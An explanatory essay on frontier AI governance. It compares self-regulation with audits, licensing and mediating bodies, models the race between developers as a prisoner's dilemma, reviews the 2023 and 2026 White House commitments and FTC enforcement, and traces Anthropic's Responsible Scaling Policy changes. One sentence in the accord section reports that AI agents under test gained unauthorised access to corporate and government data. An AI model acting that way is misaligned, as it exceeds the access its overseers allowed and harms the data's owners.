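# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI, and what independent licensing or mediation would require

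## Self-regulation, licensing and mediation: the terms and the argument

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the United States, these companies still largely decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) opens with this complaint and proposes federal hazard levels and outside examiners. Its plan matches the one that Kornbluh (2026) attributes to Senator Mark Kelly in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Many researchers and legislators want an outside body to make the decisions now left to companies, or at least to be able to overrule them. Some company heads now say something similar. On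 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block models deemed unsafe after independent testing, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A frontier developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, code and images. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, and many proposed rules use it as a threshold. For example, the campaign group ControlAI would require a licence to train any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then trains the model further to follow some instructions and refuse others, tests it for dangerous capabilities, and puts it to use.

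"Release" covers several acts, which differ in how far the developer can reverse them. Staff may use a model inside the company before any customer sees it. The developer may then offer it to a few vetted customers, or to everyone through an app or a programming interface. In these cases the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor its use and switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the trained parameters, making the model "open-weight", anyone can copy, run and alter it, and nobody can reliably recall it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats such irreversible release as a separate gap in the law.

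### Who sets the standard, who checks it, who can stop a model

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Audit | The developer or an outside standard-setter | An independent evaluator | The developer, unless a law attaches consequences to the audit |
| Licensing | A public authority | The authority or examiners it appoints | The authority, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
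| Mediating body | The body, within limits the government sets | The body or evaluators it accepts | Depends on its mandate |

Under self-regulation, companies write, check and enforce their own rules, and no outside power can compel them. The usual instrument is a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs also learned that the companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

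In an audit, an independent evaluator, meaning an outside organisation, tests the models or reviews the safety claims. How independent it can be depends on who picks and pays it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. Even an honest audit may change nothing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes the same objection to government review, arguing that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight.

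Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model (or, in some versions, train it) until an authority approves, so doubt counts against release. By contrast, the draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026 would let the Department of Commerce halt a model only by asking a federal judge, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The government would therefore have to make the case against the model, rather than the developer having to make the case for it. Something close to licensing can also arise without a statute. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the restrictions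 that the Trump administration placed on new models in June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme.

A mediating body stands between developers and government, sets or applies safety conditions, and decides whether a developer has met them. It does not settle disputes, as mediators usually do. Proposals differ in how much power they give this body. Walker (2026), writing as Google's president of global affairs, proposes an independent, federally overseen and industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify audits, but the audits would be voluntary. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that three company heads go further and want a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They disagree about who should be able to block a release. Amodei would give that power to a federal agency, while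 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers.

### The proposal

Under the proposed remedy, a mediating body would license a developer to release a frontier model only once use monitoring and safeguards against biological weapons are in place. No published plan seems to propose exactly this, so the remedy combines parts of several. The licence before release comes from the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which US senators put forward in 2024. Under that framework, an oversight entity would assess only whether a model has sufficient safeguards against four extreme risks. ControlAI's plan adds a regulator that sets standards for monitoring as well as granting licences. The mediating body comes from the industry and academic proposals for an organisation between the companies and the state.

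In use monitoring, the developer monitors how customers use its model to detect dangerous requests. Typically, software flags suspicious exchanges and people follow up on some of them. Use monitoring is easily confused with developer oversight, in which an outside body checks whether the developer keeps its safety conditions. The proposal needs both, because a licence that depends on monitoring is worth little if nobody checks that the monitoring is still running a month after release.

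The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has begun to catalogue biological safeguards. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers technical safeguards and wider societal measures, but only for severe, large-scale misuse such as making and using a bioweapon. Biology gets its own condition partly because the companies single it out. According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, warning that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on many questions.

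### Four grounds for distrusting self-regulation

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) lists four problems that any regulation must handle: competition, private knowledge, the slowness of law, and irreversible harm. Critics of self-regulation raise all four, though the problems do not all count against it in the same way.

Competition is the most familiar pressure. A company that spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for the compute behind its next model. Thomas blames this pressure for Anthropic dropping a safety pledge and OpenAI shortening its testing before release. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Amodei's own writing about a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Long-term spending could increase the pressure. Anthropic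 has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend.

Developers also know things that outsiders do not. Details of training data, training methods and test results are either trade secrets or the unwritten know-how of staff. Hatheway adds that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Kornbluh puts the annual budget of the American government's testing centre at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. So when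 a company declares a model safe, few people outside it can check. This imbalance is also the best argument for letting the companies write the rules, and a new licensing body would still face it.

Law also changes slowly. Thomas notes that rules suited to GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and he expects the gap to widen. Physicians identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust didn't begin until 1969, one of several such delays described in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). This slowness is by itself a reason to distrust statutes rather than companies, which can rewrite their safety frameworks quickly. It counts against self-regulation only because defenders of self-regulation usually rely on courts and legislatures to step in when companies misbehave, and that intervention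 may come a product generation late.

The most serious argument concerns harms that nobody can reverse or compensate for. Liability law makes the injurer pay afterwards, which gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. But no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof", and Thomas argues that developers will discount catastrophic risks because they know they would be judgment-proof. Insurance is limited too. America's entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides a further tier above that. The check for harms of this kind therefore has to come before release.

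### A two-developer example

A simple game illustrates the argument from competition. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and can either finish testing it or ship it early. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the two companies, with A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A ships early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

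If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping early. If B ships early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by shipping early. A therefore gains 1 by shipping early whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both ship early and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or dishonest.

Now suppose an outside body imposes a penalty *p* on any developer that ships early. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 − *p* by shipping early. If B ships early, A earns 1 by testing and 2 − *p* by shipping early. In both cases, A earns more by testing if *p* is greater than 1. Both developers then test, both earn 3, and nobody pays the penalty. The threat of a penalty has to be credible, though. If the body catches only one in four early releases, the expected penalty is a quarter of the fine, so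 the fine must exceed 4.

This explains why a company might ask for regulation of its own industry while refusing to slow down alone. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Behind the Curtain* that most major developers would accept a body with the power to shut models down, provided it applied to all their rivals. The evidence is thin because he is relaying private conversations, but we would expect this position from the payoffs, because a rule that binds both companies moves each from 2 to 3.

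The example has so far counted only the developers. Suppose that after both have tested, a danger remains that will cost the public 5, and that a further round of testing would remove it at a cost of 1 to each developer. Without the extra round, the developers earn 6 between them and the public loses 5, for a total of 1. With it, the developers earn 4 and the public loses nothing, for a total of 4. The extra round makes society as a whole better off by 3, but it leaves the developers worse off by 2, so they will skip it even if they trust each other completely and decide together. The penalty on shipping early does not help, because developers who skip only the extra round have still done all the testing that the industry's own standard requires.

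Racing and harm to outsiders are therefore separate problems, though much of the debate treats them as one. A rule that binds every competitor is enough to end a race, but protecting outsiders requires that whoever writes the rule give weight to losses the companies do not bear. Liability could in principle do this by making the developers pay the 5, which would make the extra testing cheap by comparison. This works for a defective chatbot but not for catastrophes whose damages exceed what any company could pay, which are the ones licensing is supposed to prevent.

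The distinction bears on proposals to let developers coordinate. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, attacks the idea of an antitrust exemption that would allow the companies to agree on a slower pace, which she regards as outsourcing regulation to the regulated. In the example, an exemption might take the developers from 2 each to 3 each, a real gain if early shipping is dangerous, but leave the public's 5 unchanged. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), written by two former federal officials, accuses the large technology companies of passing risks and costs to society for years and keeping the savings.

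The companies also have a stake in how much risk is accepted. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times commentary, Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. He may well be right, since people accept some risk from cars and medicines, but his company collects a large share of the benefits and bears a small share of the harm. The British committee concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. If developers held the decisive votes on a mediating body, it could end the race and still set the standard too low.

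### The case for leaving it to the industry

Defenders of self-regulation first argue that AI companies know more than government does about what rules would work. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* holds that nobody in government can work out sensible rules, that the companies must write them, and that heavier regulation invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the companies it regulates. Defenders' favourite precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the institute's advisory board credits its success to the quality of those experts.

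Reputation is supposed to motivate self-regulation. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, so a single plant's failure hurt every operator. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes AI companies as hostages of one another in the same way. The two-developer game can account for reputation if A and B play it over and over. Suppose each tests until the other cheats, then ships early in every later round. Testing is then worth 3 in every round, while cheating is worth 4 once and 2 in each round after that. If a developer values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, testing is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. Patient companies that can observe each other's conduct might therefore keep an agreement to test without a regulator.

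It is doubtful that AI developers are patient in this sense. A company that believes the next model could decide who leads the industry has little reason to care about later rounds, and testing is harder to observe from outside than the state of a reactor. Nuclear self-regulation also had government support, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closely monitors the same plants. The advisory board member himself says that industries regulate themselves partly for fear of something more onerous, and that government seems to have lost the ability to threaten AI companies with that. And however many rounds there are, developers still have no reason to count the public's 5, except to the extent that an accident would hurt them too.

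Liability is a stronger constraint on AI companies for ordinary harms. Khan, a critic of self-regulation, points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to these companies and that several judges have let such cases proceed. Liability works less well for catastrophic harms, because a court would act only after the harm was done and nobody would be able to pay the damages.

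The remaining worry, that rules would be premature, seems the hardest to answer in general terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may quickly go out of date, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. It added that letting a regulator update its criteria may not be enough, because better criteria are also hard to choose. On this view, an advantage of a voluntary standard is that it is easy to abandon. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but grants that it leaves questions open. A bad clause in one company's safety framework misdirects only that company,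 while a bad condition in a compulsory licence misdirects all of them, and a licence has to be compulsory to end the race.

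## Promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 followed a set of voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made those promises on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording of the promises and scores all 16 companies on them.

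### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) grouped eight commitments under safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find its flaws. They agreed to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. They agreed to "work toward information sharing" with one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

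On security, they promised to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models "in an appropriately secure environment", to limit access to staff who needed it, and to run a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses. The remaining four commitments covered marking AI-generated audio and images, publicly reporting what models can and cannot do, researching social risks, and working on problems such as climate change and cancer.

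The July text applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that marked this frontier. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September text instead compared each new model with the same company's own best model, which made more sense for signatories that were behind the leaders.

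The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept these commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish evidence of what they had done. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to test their models but not to base release decisions on the results. The companies also had not promised that outside experts would test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one. On open-weight models, they promised no more than to release weights "only when intended", which leaves the decision entirely to each company.

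### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For every company and indicator, they looked for documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company scored one if its documents showed it had kept that part of the promise, and zero otherwise.

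OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored about 37, and Apple 13. The average was 53 percent.

| Commitment | Average score | What company documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 of 16 companies got full marks, many because they make no such models |
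| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Two companies gave their trust and safety teams real authority |
| Information sharing | 53% | Two shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk that the text lists |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
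| Bounties for outside reports | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because the paper gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the score tables. The lower average fits the paper's statement that no company got full marks for weight security. Weight security is the weakest area on either average, and it matters a great deal because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The red-teaming results are more worrying for the argument about licensing, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had documents showing that they had tested for all the listed dangers, including biological ones.

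The overall average probably overstates the companies' performance. A company that made no audio or image models still got four of the 30 possible points for marking their output. It got a fifth point for belonging to a consortium set up by a government agency, and a sixth for describing what its product could do, which all 16 companies did and the market rewards anyway. The company therefore scored 20 percent without taking any serious precaution.

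But a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promises. Apart from the commitment on reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as securing model weights for companies that mostly don't develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit early signatories' business practices better, though the gap may also exist because large developers publish more.

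A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the July announcement, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI also got full marks for its bounties, although Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that its bounty programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme before the study's cut-off, or the assessors may have read a vague promise differently.

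The scores are therefore better evidence about the commitments than about the companies. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, Wang and colleagues, using a detailed rubric, could not establish from public documents whether most of the companies were protecting their model weights. They also could not tell which precautions the companies would have taken without the promises. They recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each signatory's business, and come with evidence that the public can verify.

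### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All the companies except xAI had also made commitments to the White House in 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal duties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

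IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of protection:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and aim to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
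2. **An internal team.** The company empowers staff to check that the controls, monitoring and detection systems work, and to see that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same safeguards work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process, receive the internal and external reports, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

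The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The external auditor is the largest improvement on the 2023 promises, which provided for outside experts to attack models but did not require anyone outside the company to assess whether its safeguards worked as a whole. The new commitment also covers models during training, whereas much of the 2023 red-teaming promise concerned major public releases. The clause on unintended hacking addresses a danger already seen in 2026, when AI agents under test gained unauthorised access to corporate and government data.

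The wording remains loose on the most important point, which is how much protection the controls must provide. Auditors will assess whether controls operate "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If one developer designs a filter to block 99 percent of requests for help with dangerous pathogens and another designs one to block 60 percent, an auditor could find that both work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so nothing in it would expose the difference. The companies plan to write standards together that could fill this gap, but they would then be setting the level of protection themselves.

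Public verification has not improved since 2023 and may have become harder. In 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits. The 2026 auditors report to a board committee, and neither IANS nor Business Standard mentions any duty to publish their findings. A researcher repeating the 2025 study could learn whether a company had named an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor found.

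The gap that Ee and O'Brien found between testing and release has narrowed a little, because someone at each company must now make sure that problems are remedied, which no company promised in 2023. But a company can still release a model before remedying its problems. That may be tolerable for a hosted model but not for published weights, and none of the four layers sets a condition for publishing them. The accord also treats Nvidia, best known for its chips, the same as OpenAI. Wang and colleagues criticised this kind of uniformity, though the mismatch is smaller with six signatories instead of 16.

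### After the signing

The Trump administration has since followed up on the third layer. Officials from its AI task force met the signatories (with SpaceX in place of xAI) and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is more supervision than the 2023 promises received, and it suggests that not all the signatories had a suitable auditor when they signed. No statute backs the deadline, so it still relies on the companies' wish to please the White House.

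In November 2026, two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with several governments. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories promise to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when they go badly wrong. The law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he has nothing against the declaration's content, but that it will never work without regulators to follow up.

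Voluntary promises can also affect whether regulation follows. The 2026 accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* had already listed the White House commitments among the building blocks of an American safety regime. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether such commitments would lead to regulation or block it. The administration that obtained the 2026 promises opposes heavier rules, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that such promises will block regulation.

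### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

Londono defends the accord as flexible because each company can choose an auditor suited to its systems. He also argues that the promises have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke a public promise. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Their disagreement depends largely on how much the FTC could do.

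The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a deception case over a broken safety promise would have to establish three elements.

1. **A misleading claim.** The Commission must identify what the company told people, expressly or by implication, and show that this was likely to mislead them. "An independent auditor has reviewed our biosecurity controls" is a claim that evidence can refute. "Our controls are robust" is closer to ordinary boasting.
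2. **A reasonable audience.** It must show that customers acting reasonably would have understood the claim in the misleading sense. If the company sells mainly to banks or laboratories, their understanding is the one that counts.
3. **Materiality.** The claim must be likely to affect what customers do, such as whether they buy the product. Here the accord's own wording would help the Commission, since it presents the safeguards as a way to build "trust with customers and the public".

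The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed. It can also demand internal documents, so it can get information that company secrecy kept from Wang and colleagues. The legal theory is not new, since the Commission has used this law for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

Three invented cases show how the law against deception would apply. In the first, a signatory tells customers that an outside auditor checks its safeguards but has hired nobody. The Commission should win easily. In the second, the company hires a small firm that earns most of its income from the company and gives it two days for the audit. The Commission would have to show that customers took "independent" to exclude such an arrangement, and the accord offers little help because it lets companies choose. In the third, the auditor reports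 a serious flaw and the company releases the model anyway while it works on a repair. A deception case would probably fail, because the company promised to address problems but not to delay release until it had done so. A licence required before release is meant to prevent this third case.

The looser a promise is, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it, so the flexibility Londono praises weakens the enforcement he relies on. Several of the 2023 commitments would be nearly useless in court, because a company could hold one meeting and say it "worked toward" sharing information.

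The penalties for a first deception are also weak. The case usually ends in an order to stop the misrepresentation, sometimes with required audits, and large fines generally come only if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. A developer may gain more by shipping early than it loses from an order that arrives after the release and forbids only the false claim. A company can also stay within the law by announcing that it has dropped the promise, because it is then not deceiving anyone.

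It is also unclear whether the Commission wants the job. By April 2026 it had only two of its five members, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. In September he sounded more willing to use existing law. He suggested that the developers who instruct AI agents would be liable for the harm, and that the Commission's power over undisclosed data breaches could extend to them, according to the Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Ferguson also sits on the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which manages relations with these companies, if the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump* lists its members correctly. An official in both roles might hesitate to sue over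 an accord that the president signed.

The Commission's other member, Mark Meador, has described a form of self-regulation that would be easier to enforce. In AdExchanger's *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador On Cookies*, he says self-regulation can work when a neutral third party has the industry's support and enough authority to act on complaints. His model is the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisements and refers the case to the Commission if an advertiser refuses to correct a misleading claim. The auditors in the 2026 accord report to the company's directors instead. Requiring them to refer unresolved findings to the Commission would be a modest change, and it would give the government the evidence it needs without waiting for a leak or an accident. Meador also warns that such bodies can become a venue for collusion or a pretext for large companies to shut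 out a new competitor, which is a fair worry about six companies that have agreed to meet regularly and write standards together.

A broken promise might also matter in private lawsuits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. Someone injured by an unaudited model could then argue that the developer was careless because its competitors had auditors. This argument could apply to more companies than a deception case, but only after an injury.

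## Company safety frameworks and the pause pledge Anthropic dropped

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers have tried to tie test results to release decisions, which the White House promises of 2023 did not do. Most of these frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place first.

With biological weapons, for example, the developer first sets a capability threshold, such as a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It then tests new models against that threshold, using exams on laboratory knowledge, experts who try to extract dangerous help, and occasionally trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, typically filters on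 dangerous exchanges and tighter security around the weights. The developer also promises to hold the model back until the safeguards work. Without that promise, staff still know what to build, but the framework sets no consequence if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories handling pathogens. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that governments would step in by the time models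 needed protections that no single company could provide.

Anthropic's rivals followed with their own frameworks, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

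On paper, this tied release to test results, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could rule that a model had crossed one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the 16 signatories had none a year after the deadline.

### The old pledge and the new one

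Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no such general pledge. Its promises to delay appear in an appendix on competitors and depend on those competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

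| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
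| At least one such competitor cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The appendix does not list the situation in the last row, but it follows from the conditions attached to the promises. Anthropic therefore promises to use a lead to work on safety, but does not promise to let itself fall behind. It also concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so the situation in the last row may turn out to be the usual one.

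The old pause pledge was weaker than it looked, because it had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this to cases where another developer was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but grants that people could easily get the impression that it meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

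Still, rewriting the policy differed from using the escape clause. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to claim that a particular danger had arrived, and it had said it would then press the American government to regulate. The rewrite came earlier, and Anthropic states in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

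The change is smaller for biological weapons, at least at the first threshold. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training, whatever its rivals do. At the next threshold, where a model could help a well-funded team of experts develop a novel weapon, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, which would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic itself commits only to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. Since the appendix covers only highly capable models, a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not greatly speed up research would not trigger a promised delay.

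### What version 3.0 added

In place of the general pledge, Anthropic took on several new duties:

- It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier internal ones. The report assesses the overall risk and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.
- It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress on these and says they are "not hard commitments".
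- An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk.
- The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

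Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the condition about a lead but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, which makes the review more independent. But Anthropic narrowed its promise to share the unredacted reports, from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

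Under the test in Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, accountability requires information about what a company does, a competent body that can make the company justify itself, and the power to impose consequences. Risk Reports supply much more information than Anthropic's earlier policies required. Outside reviewers could question the company's reasoning and publish their disagreement, but only in the narrow circumstances above or when the trust asks. Nobody outside Anthropic gained the power to impose consequences, since the chief executive and another company officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary company commitments the weakest in design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable models in practice.

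### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

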